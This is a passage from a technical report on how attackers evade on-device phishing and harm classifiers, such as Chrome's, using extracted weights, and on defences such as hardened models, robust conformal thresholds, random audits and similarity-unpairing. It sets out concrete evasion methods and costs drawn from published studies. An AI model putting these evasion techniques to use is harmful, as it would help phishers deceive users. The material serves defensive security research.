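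Temperature scaling gave no protection. The scaled network had an ECE of 0.034 on ordinary images, but the same attack raised it to 0.643. The provider fits the temperature to ordinary items before release, and the attacker then alters new items in whatever direction does the most damage.

A harm score is less vulnerable to an attack that has to keep the model's top answer. With two classes, a page that the model classifies as harmful still scores at least 0.5 after such an attack, so the attacker could push it below a threshold of 0.8, but not below one of 0.2 without changing the answer.

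Obadinma and colleagues found it easier to lower a model's confidence than to raise it. Starting from about 90%, they needed an average of 8.5 runs of ResNet-50 to lower its confidence by 10 points and 36.5 runs to raise it by 10. For a ViT, a different type of network, they needed 20 and 884. Log-odds explain part of the difference, since going from 0.9 to 0.8 changes them by 0.8, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes them by 2.4. Even so, a phisher needs only the easier change, because lowering the model's confidence that a page is harmful lowers the harm score.

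Small models were no safer than large ones. The last attack in the table raised the ECE to 0.53 for ResNet-18 and 0.54 for the much deeper ResNet-152, and it took fewer runs on the small network, an average of 53 compared with 81. These attacks were also harder to detect than attacks that change the answer. When the attack only raised confidence, one detector's accuracy on the 100-class photographs fell from 98% to 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

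### How an attacker escapes the conformal guarantee

The conformal guarantee assumes that new pages are exchangeable with the calibration pages. An attacker who checks a page's score before publishing it breaks that assumption, because they can choose where the page ranks among the calibration pages. In the earlier example with 999 phishing pages, the threshold was 0.0036. According to the linear formula, a page needs a change of at least 0.86 to get under that threshold, about twice the change needed for a threshold of 0.2.

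*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) states the problem formally for software that detects attacks in network traffic. If the scores of altered items are distributed differently from those of ordinary items, the threshold cuts off a different share of them. When an attacker makes the true class look less likely, coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right label, falls below its target. The method sets no lower limit on coverage, which can fall as far as zero.

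At the corresponding extreme, a harm filter would miss 100% of altered pages. The provider would still measure a miss rate of about 1% on its calibration set, because that set contains no altered pages.

Coverage can also fall short by a smaller amount. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested language models that answer questions in a group. With a coverage target of 90%, coverage fell to 73.9% when the other members of the group all gave the same wrong answer, so errors were 2.6 times as common as the target allowed. A rule for when to act and when to escalate also failed when it had been fitted to answers given without this pressure. The setting is far from phishing detection, but here too someone else's behaviour caused the failure by changing the scores after the provider had fixed the threshold.

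A provider can try to restore the guarantee by calibrating on altered items. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that coverage under attack changed steadily with the strength of the alterations used for calibration, and that a suitable strength kept coverage near its target over a range of attacks. The provider of a harm filter would have to guess how large a change attackers will make. The resulting threshold would be lower, so the filter would escalate more harmless pages. An attacker with the weights could also see the threshold and make a larger change.

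*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that an attacker can make prediction sets uselessly long without reducing coverage. Attackers can also force needless escalation. In *FORCED DEFERRAL*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a cascade sent nearly all of them to its stronger model, even when its threshold would have sent only a small share of ordinary images.

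### Evidence from Chrome

Google's developers expected attacks on their phishing classifier to be limited or expensive. According to Liang and colleagues, the developers believed that a phisher could not hide a page from the classifier while keeping it both useful and similar to the site it imitated.

Liang and colleagues tested this attack on the older, logistic-regression classifier. Google had hashed the model's features, but the researchers fully recovered 84.8% of its 2,130 scoring rules. They then altered 100 recent phishing pages, and all 100 passed the check in the latest version of Chrome. On average, two to four added features per page were enough, depending on the type of feature, and an attacker could hide the additions from visitors.

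One imitation of Chase Bank's login page initially scored 0.9986, then 0.2784 after six additions. In logits, the score fell from 6.6 to −1.0, a drop of 7.5. Getting under a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.5 would have required a drop of 9.5, which would perhaps have taken two more additions of similar weight.

They suggested replacing the classifier with a deep neural network, because it would be hard to work out how each part of a page affects the network's output. Chrome's newer image classifier is a deep neural network, but it did no better when a team including three of the same researchers tested it in 2023.

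Miao and colleagues collected 135 real phishing pages that the image classifier detected, including imitations of Microsoft, PayPal and Netflix. After they made small changes to the pages' appearance, all 135 evaded the classifier they had extracted from the browser. Preparing each altered image took an average of 10.7 minutes on an ordinary processor, and 93% took less than half an hour. An attacker can do this work before the page goes online, so the short life of phishing sites is no obstacle. Only 20 pages needed further changes to evade the older classifier as well.

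Compression did not protect the model. Most attacks on image classifiers use calculations that its 8-bit format doesn't support, but Miao and colleagues rebuilt the model in a standard format that supports them. In a trial run, the two versions gave the same verdict on all 20 pages.

In a test of whether people would notice the changes, 23 computer science students looked at a mixture of altered and unaltered phishing pages for five seconds each and were asked to point out any abnormal areas. They correctly spotted the alterations on 34.0% of the altered pages, but they also reported alterations on 33.1% of the unaltered ones. This suggests that the changes were hard to tell from the ordinary oddities of a phishing page. The students weren't asked whether they would trust the pages, so the result doesn't show how many people they would have deceived.

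The study has other limits. The researchers kept the altered pages on a local server, and Chrome doesn't run the classifier on pages with local addresses, so they removed that exception from their own copy of Chromium. They didn't test the pages against Google's server model. In normal use, a page that evades both classifiers doesn't trigger a request to that model, but Google's crawlers might still find the page. The screenshot also depends on the size of the visitor's window, so a page that passes at one size might not pass at another.

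### How much the weights help

An attacker without the weights can find inputs that fool a similar model and hope they also fool the real one. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, measured how much better an attacker does with the actual model. They extracted 244 models from Android apps and converted 226 of them to a format that allows full analysis. They attacked nine image classifiers, some from apps and some from a public collection. For five of these classifiers, the table gives the share of correctly classified images that the model got wrong after the images were altered.

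| Task | Smallest change, real model | 10 times larger, real model | 100 times larger, real model | 100 times larger, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 89.0% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 10.2% |
| Plants | 72.3% | 80.4% | 99.9% | 41.4% |
| Insects | 41.8% | 53.8% | 96.3% | 23.9% |
| Skin cancer | 1.9% | 20.6% | 100% | 3.0% |
| Sign language | 0.6% | 31.1% | 100% | 12.4% |

For everyday objects, the attack with the real model worked almost nine times as often as the attack with a substitute, even though it made a change only one hundredth the size. Some classifiers were much more resistant than others. Four of the nine withstood the smallest change at least 97% of the time, but none withstood the largest more than 4% of the time.

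The table counts any wrong answer as a success, but a phisher needs the specific answer "benign". When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong answer, the smallest change worked at most 19% of the time, while the largest still worked between 72% and almost 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Attacks on confidence also transfer only partly from one model to another. When Obadinma and colleagues altered images to lower a ViT's confidence, ResNet-50's mean confidence on them fell from 0.916 to 0.780, whereas attacking ResNet-50 directly lowered it to 0.465. Keeping the weights secret would therefore make evasion harder without preventing it, but a provider that puts the model on every phone has little chance of keeping them secret.

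### The price of a wider threshold

A provider might try lowering the threshold until the changes an attacker must make to stay under it become obvious to people. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, estimated the drawbacks of doing this in client-side scanning, where a messaging app compares each picture with a database of known illegal images. The app turns the picture into a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. It flags the picture if the fingerprint is within a distance T of one in the database. A larger T flags more pictures, so raising T is like lowering a harm-score threshold.

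Researchers tested five fingerprinting algorithms on ordinary photographs, using three values of the distance threshold T for each. The attacker could run the algorithm but didn't need to know how it worked. In 10,000 attempts per algorithm, the attack moved every picture's fingerprint farther than T from the original fingerprint, except for one picture with one algorithm. The changes to the pictures were small even at the largest values of T.

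The table gives their rough estimates of how many innocent pictures three of the algorithms would flag each day on WhatsApp. The estimates assume 4.5 billion pictures a day, of which one in 10,000 is illegal, and a database of 100,000 images.

| Algorithm | Smallest T | Middle T | Largest T |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
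| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |

At the widest thresholds, with a database of 500,000 images, only 23.4% of altered pictures evaded PDQ and only 3.4% evaded pHash. But the system caught the rest largely by accident, because so many fingerprints were within T of some unrelated picture in the database. Innocent pictures matched for the same reason. Even with the smaller database, pHash at its largest T flagged 73% of them, so a flag would be very weak evidence that a picture was illegal.

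Jain and colleagues proved a close counterpart of the linear formula for a version of pHash with continuous values. If we ignore the steps that blur and shrink the picture, the attacker's change must have a length of at least T. Raising T from 0.6 to 1.6 therefore makes the minimum change 2.7 times as large. By their estimates, it also raises the number of innocent pictures flagged each day from 18 million to 660 million, about 37 times as many. At T = 1.6, the minimum change to a picture of 32 by 32 pixels is still only about 5% of the brightness range per pixel.

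These figures don't carry over directly to a phishing classifier, which learns what harmful pages have in common instead of matching known ones. A classifier that separated harmful and harmless pages very well could use a low threshold with far fewer needless escalations. In both cases, though, attackers concentrate on their own few items, while a lower threshold makes the provider escalate more of everyone's.

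### When the argument fails

The attacker needs an item that scores below t and is still harmful. No such item exists if lowering the score removes the harm. An insult softened enough to pass may no longer be insulting. A scam message has to ask for money or a password, so the scammer has little room to change the score if the classifier responds only to that request. Pictures are much easier for attackers, who can change thousands of pixels slightly without changing what people see.

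Under the linear formula, such constraints increase the change an attacker has to make. Suppose the attacker can change only some of the features without spoiling the page, and the weights on those features have a length of 2 instead of 10. The smallest change that brings the score under a threshold of 0.2 then rises from 0.44 to 2.2.

There may also be a limit to how far an attacker can move the features. Suppose the attacker can lower the page's logit by at most 4 while keeping the page convincing. A page that starts at 3 can then get down to −1, a score of 0.27. The device passes this page at a threshold of 0.5 but escalates it at 0.2. In this case, lowering the threshold stops the attack, which could be well worth the extra escalations.

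A provider can't easily know that it is in this situation. Classifiers often respond to details unrelated to the harm, as Pinneri and Louizos found with differently worded refusals. Failed attacks aren't proof either, because a better search might succeed. Jain and colleagues describe even the small changes they made as an upper estimate of what an attacker needs.

The argument also depends on the attacker's copy giving the same scores as the victims' copies. A page that scores just below the threshold on one build may score above it on another that the provider compressed differently. Attackers can allow for this by testing several builds or aiming for a lower score, but an attacker who has only an outdated copy is closer to the position of one with a substitute model.

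Chrome can still catch a page that stays under the threshold. Whatever the classifier's score, Chrome checks addresses against its lists of dangerous sites, and a page that locks the keyboard or fills the screen can trigger a separate check. A scammer who relies on one of those tricks has to give it up or risk that check.

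## Defences against an attacker who knows the threshold

An attacker who holds the weights can make small changes to a page, check its score on their own copy of the classifier, and count on the phone to send nothing to the server. A provider can interfere with these steps by training the classifier to resist small changes, lowering the threshold to allow for them, escalating some items at random, or running a server model that still classifies the changed page correctly. These defences make evasion harder, but none stops an attacker who can change the page in any way, and each has drawbacks for the provider or its users.

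### Hardening the classifier

After all 135 altered phishing pages evaded Chrome's image classifier, Miao and colleagues tried two ways to strengthen it. One was to smooth each screenshot before classifying it, to weaken isolated changes to pixels. They used a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of the 5-by-5 block around it, and a Gaussian filter, which replaces it with a weighted average over a 9-by-9 block. With smoothing, the classifier detected 92 of the 135 pages (68.1%).

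The other defence was adversarial training, which means training a model further on altered examples with their correct labels. Miao and colleagues retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages and tested it on the other 85. The retrained classifier detected all 85, so its miss rate on pages altered in the same way is probably under 3.5%.

Neither test included an attacker who adapted to the defence. The researchers designed all 135 pages to fool the original model. A real attacker could extract the retrained model from the next browser update and run the same search against it. Finding the altered 48-by-48 image took only 88 seconds on average, and scaling the changes up to full size took the rest of the 10.7 minutes per page.

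An attacker can also account for a Gaussian filter by adding it as a layer to their copy of the classifier, because the filter is a fixed weighted average. If a linear classifier with weights w scores the filtered version Gx of a picture x, its logit is w·Gx + b, the same as that of a linear classifier with weights Gᵀw and bias b applied to x. The formula for the smallest change therefore still applies, with the new weights and margin. Filtering makes evasion harder only if it shortens the weight vector by a larger proportion than it shrinks the page's margin.

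Miao and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and expect attackers to find ways around any particular defence. They recommend retraining the classifier regularly. That would force attackers to repeat their work, but this takes only ten minutes of computing per page.

They also didn't report how many harmless pages the strengthened classifier flagged. A model could detect all 85 altered pages by giving every page a higher score. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that image classifiers trained this way were 10% to 20% less accurate than ordinary ones.

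Miao and colleagues also suggest concentrating on the parts of a page that a phisher can't easily change. A phisher can redesign the background but needs the login form to look like the real one, so the browser would store a numerical description of each real form. When a page closely resembled a stored form, the browser would check whether the page's address belonged to the form's owner. The researchers didn't test this idea, and attackers might be able to change their form's description without changing how it looks, as they can with the picture fingerprints used in client-side scanning.

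### Robust conformal prediction

Unlike adversarial training, robust conformal prediction gives a guarantee against new attacks, provided they change the page by no more than a chosen amount. It starts with the ordinary conformal threshold, which misses at most, say, 1% of harmful pages on average, and lowers it by the most that such a change could lower a page's score.

To guarantee a maximum miss rate under attack, the provider needs a limit on how quickly the score can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input a distance ε never changes the output by more than L × ε. For the logit of a linear classifier, L is the length of the weight vector. If L is 10 and the provider wants to allow for input changes of up to 0.1, the logit can fall by at most 1, so the provider lowers a logit threshold of 2.67 to 1.67. A page that had at least a 99% chance of reaching 2.67 before the attacker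 altered it has at least a 99% chance of reaching 1.67 afterwards. The miss rate therefore stays at or below 1%, whatever method the attacker used to find the change.

The table applies this to the earlier example in which the logits of harmful and harmless pages follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means 5 apart. It shows the worst case for altered pages.

| Largest possible drop in the logit (L × ε) | Altered pages missed at the old threshold | Altered pages missed at the lowered threshold | Harmless pages escalated at the lowered threshold |
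|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 0.37% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 1% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 37% | 1% | 25% |

A provider that can't accept the extra escalations can still estimate its exposure, shown in the second column. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this for every size of change at once. For a harm filter, the provider would take a set of harmful pages that weren't used for calibration, count those whose logits are less than L × ε above the threshold, and add a margin for sampling error. Reusing the calibration set would make the estimate invalid, a mistake that Massena and colleagues found in an earlier guarantee of this kind and in a later paper that repeated it.

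Lowering the threshold takes one subtraction and adds no work on the phone, but finding L is harder. Calculating it exactly is generally impractical for a deep network, and multiplying the limits for each layer usually gives a figure that is far too high. Massena and colleagues instead used networks designed to keep L at 1 or less. A provider can convert such a network to ordinary weights after training, but the provider can't apply the method to an existing classifier without a good estimate of its L.

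On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method produced prediction sets that averaged 111 labels and contained the right one 97.4% of the time. The target was at least 90% after any change of length up to 0.02, and the excess shows how cautious the method is. A rival method that doesn't need a special network returned all 1,000 labels for every image and took 7.9 seconds per image, compared with 0.012. These results don't translate directly into escalation rates, but sets of 111 labels suggest that robustness still makes predictions much less specific.

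The guarantee also covered only tiny changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.02 can move about 26 of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 picture by one step on the usual 256-level scale. Attack research often allows every value to move by eight steps, so the change can be about 600 times as long.

A phisher can go further still, because a phishing page only has to be convincing. Few visitors would object if a whole page were slightly darker, by 0.05 on the same scale. In the 48-by-48 picture that Chrome classifies, this change has a length of 4.2, almost ten times the 0.44 that was enough to evade the linear classifier in the previous section. With L = 10, allowing for a change that large would mean lowering the logit threshold by 42, and the phone would then escalate practically everything. A phisher can also design a new kind of page from scratch, which the guarantee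 doesn't cover because it isn't an altered version of an ordinary page.

### Low thresholds and compressed models

The provider of a compressed harm classifier should subtract from the threshold's logit, not from the harm score. If an attacker can change the logit by at most L × ε, the score can change by at most L × ε/4, because the curve that turns logits into scores has a slope of 1/4 at its steepest point, where the score is 0.5. At a score of 0.01 the slope is only about 0.01, so this limit is much too large there. If L is 1 and ε is 0.04, subtracting the limit from a threshold of 0.01 gives zero, and the phone escalates everything. Subtracting 0.04 from the threshold's logit lowers the threshold only to about 0.0096.

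Quantization also weakens the limit. A quantized network's output changes in steps, so a tiny change to the input can make it jump, and the network strictly has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose rounding never moves a logit by more than r. It might raise the original page's logit by r and lower the altered page's by r, so the provider has to allow for a drop of L × ε + 2r. With L = 1, ε = 0.02 and r = 0.05, the allowance grows from 0.02 to 0.12. Measuring r on ordinary pages isn't enough, because an attacker can search for pages where the rounding error is unusually large.

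### Noisy copies and attacked calibration sets

Randomized smoothing can supply a limit for networks without a known L. The device adds random noise to many copies of an item, scores them all, and records the share that reach a chosen cut-off. This share changes gradually as the item changes, even if the underlying score changes abruptly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a change to the item of length ε lowers Φ⁻¹(share) by at most ε/σ, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If 90% of the noisy copies of a phishing page reach the cut-off and ε is half of σ, at least 78% still reach it after the change.

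Older versions of this method needed about 10,000 copies per item. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to about 150 for small photographs. Running the classifier 150 times for each page would still be hard to justify on a phone. Using the method only on pages just below the threshold would save work but miss altered pages that score much lower.

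Qian and Xing's method of calibrating on attacked examples needs less computation and can keep coverage near its target over a range of attack strengths. They approximate the width of this range as the acceptable error in coverage divided by the product of two quantities: how steeply the model's score responds to changes, and how densely scores cluster around the threshold. The range is therefore narrow for a model whose scores change sharply. Calibrating on stronger attacks shifts the range upwards.

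The experiments used an attack that calculates the most damaging direction once and takes a single step. An attacker who has the weights can take many steps and recalculate the direction each time, which usually does more damage for a change of the same size. A provider that calibrated on one-step attacks could therefore miss more pages than it expected.

### Why mixing thresholds can help

An attacker who knows a fixed threshold knows which pages will pass. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, examined whether a defender should choose the threshold at random instead. In their model, each possible attack has a reward R, and the attacker incurs a penalty c if the defender detects it. The defender loses what the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for false alarms.

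They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own. A fixed rule is usually not part of one. The attacker would choose the most rewarding attack that the rule allows, and the defender would then want a different rule. In equilibrium, the defender mixes several thresholds so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing one attack over another. If π is the probability of flagging an attack, two attacks are equally attractive when

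R₁ − cπ₁ = R₂ − cπ₂, or π₂ − π₁ = (R₂ − R₁)/c

Suppose three attacks have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty for detection is 4. To make the attacks' expected payoffs equal, the defender has to raise the probability of flagging by 0.25 with each step in reward. If the defender never flags the mildest attack, it flags the others with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5. The expected payoffs are then 1, 2 − 4 × 0.25 and 3 − 4 × 0.5, which all equal 1. To produce these probabilities, the defender flags attacks with rewards of 2 or more a quarter of the time, only the attack with a reward of 3 another quarter of the time, and nothing the other half.

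The advantage of mixing appears when we include harmless users. Suppose 80% of them behave much like the mildest attack, 15% like the middle one and 5% like the strongest. Harmless users outnumber attackers four to one, and each false alarm counts as a loss of 2.

| Rule | Attacker's best choice | Attacker's payoff | Harmless users flagged | Defender's loss per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | Reward 3 | 3 | 0% | 3.0 |
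| Flag reward 3 | Reward 2 | 2 | 5% | 2.4 |
| Flag rewards 2 and 3 | Reward 1 | 1 | 20% | 2.6 |
| Mix the three rules above | Any | 1 | 6.25% | 1.5 |

Mixing limits the attacker to the same payoff as the strictest rule in the table but flags less than a third as many harmless users. The defender's loss is 1.5 whichever attack the attacker chooses, so the defender needn't assume the attacker has worked out the equilibrium.

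### Limits of mixed thresholds in a harm filter

Dritsoula and colleagues' thresholds apply to the attacker's reward, not to a harm score. The two correspond only if lowering a page's score also lowers the attacker's reward. A scammer who softens a demand for money to get a lower score may lose some victims, and random thresholds could then discourage the stronger wording. But if a phisher can lower a page's score without making the page less convincing, the reward is the same at every score. The phisher would choose the lowest score available, and mixing in higher thresholds would achieve nothing. Chrome's image classifier may be close to this case, since people found it hard to tell altered phishing pages from unaltered ones.

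The attacker's loss from being detected also has to be large enough. If it were 1 instead of 4, an attacker certain to be caught using the strongest attack would still gain 3 − 1 = 2, more than the mildest attack gains with no risk of detection. Phishers who replace their sites within minutes may lose very little when a provider detects one.

Finally, attackers in the model keep the reward even when the defender detects them. Dritsoula and colleagues consider this realistic for malicious apps that make money before a store removes them, but not for spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it. It is also unrealistic for a phishing page that the browser blocks before the victim types a password. If detection cancels the reward and also carries the penalty of 4, the attacker is indifferent when (1 − π)R − 4π is the same for every attack. The flagging probabilities in the example become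 0, 0.17 and 0.29, so less frequent flagging is enough to make the attacks equally attractive. However, the proof that the defender should mix thresholds on the reward no longer applies.

### How often random audits find an attack

A random audit sends the server a small random share of the items that scored below the threshold. This is like occasionally setting the threshold to zero, so even a very low score doesn't guarantee that a page never reaches the server. At an audit rate of 2%, the chance of selecting at least one of 50 visits to a page is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%.

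| Visits to the page | Chance of at least one audit at a 0.1% rate | At a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 64% |
| 200 | 18% | 98% |

The server also has to recognise the page as harmful. If it has a 90% chance of recognising a page and always gives the same page the same verdict, the chance of detection over 50 visits is 0.9 × 64%, or 57%. Detection comes too late for earlier visitors, but the provider can then block the address for everyone else. Attackers can reduce the risk of detection by spreading their victims over many short-lived pages with a few visits each.

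Audits rarely prevent enough losses directly to cover their cost. In the earlier example of a day's traffic, 9.88 million items scored below the threshold of 0.011, and 100 of them were harmful. Auditing 2% of these items would send another 197,600 to the server, more than the 120,000 it already receives, and would include about two harmful ones. At 0.5 per escalation, the audit would cost 98,800 and directly prevent losses of about 90. If the server had spare capacity for only 80,000 items, the audit rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

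### Using audits to estimate misses

The better reason to run audits is that they supply labels for items the phone would otherwise never send. The provider can estimate the number of missed items as

harmful items found by audits ÷ (audit rate × server's catch rate)

With 100 missed items a day, a 2% audit selects about 60 in a month, and a server that catches 90% recognises 54 of them. Dividing 54 by 0.018 (2% of 90%) gives 3,000, the correct total for the month, with a typical sampling error of about 14%. One day's audit would be too small to estimate the normal miss rate, but it could reveal an attack. If phishers began hiding another 1,000 pages a day, the number found each day would rise from about 2 to about 20.

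The estimate will be too low if the server misses many of the same pages as the phone. If the server recognises only 10% of the newly hidden pages, for example, the audits would find two more missed pages a day instead of 18, and the provider would estimate about 110 extra misses instead of 1,000. Human reviewers could check the server's verdicts, but with 1,100 harmful items among 9.88 million, they would have to look at about 9,000 random items to find one.

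Audits also fix a problem with the conformal rule, which can't produce a lower threshold if every known harmful page came from an earlier escalation. The provider can keep a random 2% of the escalated items as well, to sample both sides of the threshold at the same rate. In the example, about 10,000 harmful items a day would yield 200 in the sample. The server would recognise about 180 of them, so the provider would have the 999 it needs within six days. The sample would still lack the harmful pages that the server failed to recognise, and attackers could change their methods after the provider set the new threshold.

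### Keeping the draw unpredictable

Knowing the audit rate does not let an attacker avoid audits, but predicting which visits the phone will select would. Suppose the phone selected 2% of pages by a calculation on their addresses. An attacker with the software could do the same calculation and discard any address it selected. Each address would have a 98% chance of escaping selection, so finding a usable one would take 1.02 tries on average. Hiding a secret key in the app would not help for long, because attackers could extract it along with the weights.

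The phone should use a secure random number generator to make a new draw for each visit. Separate draws matter even when attackers can't predict the result. If every phone made the same choice about a page, 50 visits would give the provider only one 2% chance to select it, rather than 50.

The provider could audit more heavily just below the threshold, where harmful items are more common in ordinary traffic. However, an attacker who can reach any score will aim for the range with the lowest audit rate, so the provider can't neglect very low scores. Audits are also much less useful when device owners themselves want to evade the check, because the owners can interfere with the random selection of items to audit.

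Nearly all audited items are harmless, and sending them to the server reduces the user's privacy. If someone opens 100 pages a day, a 2% audit would send about 730 harmless pages a year. Escalation, at the 0.11% rate in the first section's example, would send about 40. If a person visited pages about an illness ten times, there would be an 18% chance that the audit sent at least one of them.

A provider could limit audits to users who have agreed to share samples of page content, although the results might not represent other users. It could also collect only the address and have a crawler fetch the page, but the address can reveal private information, and some scam sites show crawlers a different page.

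### Attacks that transfer to the server model

An audit achieves little if the changes that fooled the phone's model also fool the server's. This is especially likely when the provider made the phone's model by compressing the server's. Hong and colleagues tested 19 pairs of image classifiers, each with a large model on a server and a smaller one that the attacker could examine. The attacker could also send the server up to 4,000 queries per image, each containing an altered image, and read the probabilities it returned.

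The table gives results for a ResNet-50 server model that classified small photographs into ten classes. For attacks that used no queries, the last column compares the drop in the server model's accuracy with the drop from an attack designed on the server model itself.

| Model the attacker had | Average queries | Success rate with queries | Damage without queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% | – |
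| Separately trained ResNet-50 | 864 | 82% | 66% |
| 8-bit copy of the server model | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 distilled from the server model | 752 | 85% | 70% |
| NASNet distilled from the server model | 1,713 | 62% | 40% |

Hong and colleagues summarise the effect of publishing a compressed model as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the queries an attacker needs, but the reduction depends heavily on the compression method. The 8-bit copy reduced queries about 200-fold compared with having no model, and a pruned copy was nearly as useful. The distilled ResNet-18 reduced them only about fourfold, little better than a model the attacker could have trained without the provider's help. The distilled NASNet, which has a different structure, was even less useful.

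A provider would have trouble noticing 14 queries but might block an account that sent 3,000. Attackers may not need any queries if the phone's model is a quantized copy, because altered images that fooled the copy also fooled the original.

In tests on commercial services, Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced device models that did the same calculations as the server versions, apart from quantization and different software. Attacks on the server succeeded almost every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, having the device model gave no advantage in the query-based attack, but the researchers could only approximate the calculations they needed because the model's format didn't support them. Miao and colleagues later rebuilt Chrome's model from the same kind of format with those calculations available, so the AutoML result may understate the risk.

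### Similarity-unpairing

Hong and colleagues proposed a defence called similarity-unpairing, which retrains the phone's model to respond to different small changes from the server's. For each image, they calculated the input gradient, a list of how much a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. They then trained the phone's model to minimise

loss = CE + λ × S

where CE is the usual cross-entropy for the correct label, S is the cosine similarity between the two models' input gradients, and λ sets the weight on making them different. An attack follows the phone model's gradient, so if the server's gradient points in another direction, the same change should do less damage there.

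The table shows the results when they compressed the model first and then applied the defence.

| Phone model and task | Queries before and after | Attack success before and after | Phone model's accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, ten classes | 14 → 1,132 | 100% → 74% | 91% → 91% |
| Pruned, ten classes | 20 → 881 | 100% → 81% | 88% → 91% |
| Distilled ResNet-18, ten classes | 752 → 2,337 | 85% → 43% | 88% → 84% |
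| Distilled NASNet, ten classes | 1,714 → 1,114 | 62% → 78% | 82% → 88% |
| 8-bit, ImageNet | 13 → 240 | 100% → 97% | 76% → 73% |
| Pruned, ImageNet | 12 → 64 | 100% → 98% | 73% → 74% |

On the small photographs, the defence removed much of the advantage of having a quantized or pruned copy. On ImageNet, attacks needed more queries but still nearly always succeeded. The attack became easier with the distilled NASNet, which was already unlike the server's model. The extra training also made the NASNet more accurate, which may have made it a better guide to the server's model.

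The order of the steps matters because applying the defence before quantization cut the 8-bit model's accuracy on the small photographs from 91% to 68%. In tests of the weight λ on an uncompressed copy, a value of 1 raised the number of queries from 29 to 3,412 with little loss of accuracy, but a value of 10 reduced accuracy to 72% and protected the server far less.

Hong and colleagues don't know whether an attacker could design a stronger attack that gets around the defence, or learn more by comparing several releases of a phone model. The frequent retraining that Miao and colleagues recommend could therefore have a drawback, since it gives attackers more releases to compare. The defence can't protect a server model whose compressed copy is already public, because attackers can keep using the old copy. It also doesn't protect the phone's own model, because the attacker still has its weights.

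### Agreement with the server

A provider has good reasons to make the phone's model agree with the server's. Distillation can make a small model more accurate, and the provider can use the server's verdicts to set the phone's threshold without human labels. If the models disagree too often, the phone will fail to escalate pages that the server would have recognised as harmful. But in Hong and colleagues' tests, the quantized and pruned models were both the most faithful copies and the most useful to attackers.

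Two models can give similar scores on ordinary pages and still be vulnerable to different changes. Hong and colleagues found that the similarity of two models' input gradients was a better predictor of how well attacks transferred than the similarity of their outputs. Training the models to have different outputs also protected them less. At best, it lowered the attack success rate to 80%, compared with 15% for training them to have different gradients. A provider can therefore try to keep the scores similar on ordinary pages while making the gradients different.

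It is less clear how often the device model still agrees with the server model after unpairing. The unpaired 8-bit model for small photographs was still 91% accurate, the same as the server model. Those accuracies guarantee only that the two models agree on at least 82% of the images, whereas a faithful 8-bit copy would agree with the server model on nearly all of them. In a harm filter, the new disagreements could include harmful pages that now score below the threshold. The provider would have to refit the threshold and measure how many more pages it must escalate to keep the same miss rate.

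The server can also use signals that don't depend on the page's pixels, such as the site's age or reports from other users. Dritsoula and colleagues simulated a defender who added a second signal to detect network attacks. The second signal helped most while the attacker was unaware of it. Once the attacker adapted, the defender lost much of the gain but still did better than with one signal. If the phone lacks the extra signals, the provider may have to escalate more pages to use them.
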